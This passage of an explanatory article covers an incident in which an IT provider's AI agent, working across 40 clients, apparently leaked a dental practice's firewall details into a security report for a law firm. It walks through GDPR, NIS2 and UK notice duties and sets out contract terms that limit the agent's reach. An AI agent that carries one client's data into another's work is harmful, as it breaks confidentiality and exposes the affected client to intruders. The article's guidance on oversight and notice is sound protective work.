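| Provider tells the practice | Without undue delay | Yes under the GDPR, because the report names an employee |
| Practice tells the data protection authority | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Practice tells the employee | Without undue delay | If the risk to the employee is high |
| Provider tells the national authority under NIS2 | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Only if the provider is large enough and the incident is significant |
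| Provider tells the UK regulator, then the practice | 24 and 72 hours, then as soon as practicable | Not until the UK bill's duties are in force, and with the same two conditions |

If the provider phones the practice at noon on Monday, the practice has until noon on Thursday to report. If the provider finishes its investigation first and phones on Friday, the practice still gets its 72 hours, but it has spent the week with an outdated firewall that outsiders know about. The provider should therefore phone early and add details later, as the European guidelines also recommend.

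Without the employee's name, the GDPR may not apply at all, because a company firewall's address usually doesn't identify a person. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that an internet address is personal data if whoever holds it has legal means to identify the person behind it. A small provider is also exempt from NIS2. So a leak of purely technical details, the part most useful to an intruder, may not trigger any of the notices in the table. The practice would then depend on its contract for notice.

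Although the law firm isn't the victim, the provider has to contact it to have the report deleted and find out who has read it. The provider can ask the firm to delete a numbered section without saying whose firewall it describes. It should also check whether the law firm's details were disclosed to the other client.

### How telling A can identify B

The practice will immediately ask who received its details. The provider also owes confidentiality to the law firm, which may not want others to know that it uses this provider or has just commissioned a security report.

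The GDPR doesn't require a breach notice to name the recipient. The UK bill's original wording for digital service providers requires the nature of the incident and why the customer is likely to suffer harm, but not other customers' names. The practice still can't judge the risk without knowing something about the recipient. A law firm that has confirmed it deleted the data is much less worrying than a company run by a former employee with a grudge.

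A sensible first notice might describe the recipient as "another client, bound by professional confidentiality, which has confirmed that it deleted the report". If the provider serves only one law firm in a small town, even this may identify the firm, and "another client" is safer. The provider can ask the law firm for permission to name it.

The provider may eventually have to name the recipient. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that people can generally ask a controller who received their data, not just what kinds of recipient did. If that extends to accidental recipients, the employee could ask the practice, which would have to get the answer from the provider.

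Evidence causes the same difficulty. Article 28 lets a client audit its processor, but the records that explain this leak come from the agent's session for the law firm. The provider can give the practice extracts with the law firm's details removed. If the practice doesn't trust the extracts, an independent auditor who owes confidentiality to both clients could read the full log and report only what concerns the practice.

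### What a client can put in the contract

A client can't inspect the other 39 clients' sessions, but it can require the provider to run its own work in a certain way.

| Term | What to ask for | The provider's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| One-client credentials | No session that reaches this client's systems can reach another's | Setup costs, and old tools with a single key for everyone |
| Separate memory | A store of its own, which the provider deletes when the contract ends | Slower repairs, because the agent can't reuse other clients' notes |
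| Logs | A record of each agent action, with its ticket and session | Storage, and staff time to remove other clients' details |
| Test results | The latest contamination tests, repeated after each change of model | New models reach clients later |
| Power to revoke | A contact who will stop the agent and cancel its live tokens within an hour | Engineers have to do the work by hand |
| Notice of leaks | A fixed number of hours, covering technical details and accidents | Early reports will sometimes be wrong |

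The objection about memory is the weakest, because sharing experience between users brought only a small benefit in the tests described earlier, and the provider can still share procedures that an engineer has reviewed. Providing test results also takes less work than it seems, because the tests use invented tenants and one report can go to all 40 clients without revealing anything about any of them. Waiting for the tests does delay new models, which may resist attacks better.

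A client that switches the agent off should expect slower service or a higher price, because people will have to do the work manually. The provider and client can fairly negotiate those terms, as long as the client can stop the agent first and discuss the bill afterwards.

A notice term should also specify who will make contact on each side and how, because a genuine warning that asks a client to change its passwords looks a lot like a fraudulent one. Business Quarter cites a survey of 1,000 UK adults for the email software company Exclaimer, in which 46% had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Exclaimer recommends setting up a trusted channel in advance.

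A dental practice that is one of 40 clients has little bargaining power, so the provider will probably offer it standard terms. But the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, which gives even a small client a reason to insist on an answer about the agent. If the practice can get only one of these terms, it should choose credentials limited to a single client, because their benefit doesn't depend on what other clients negotiate. A client's own caution barely lowers its risk in a shared session, as the earlier 40-client illustration showed.

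If the provider has an old tool that it can't restrict to one client, the contract can list it as an exception and require engineers to operate it.
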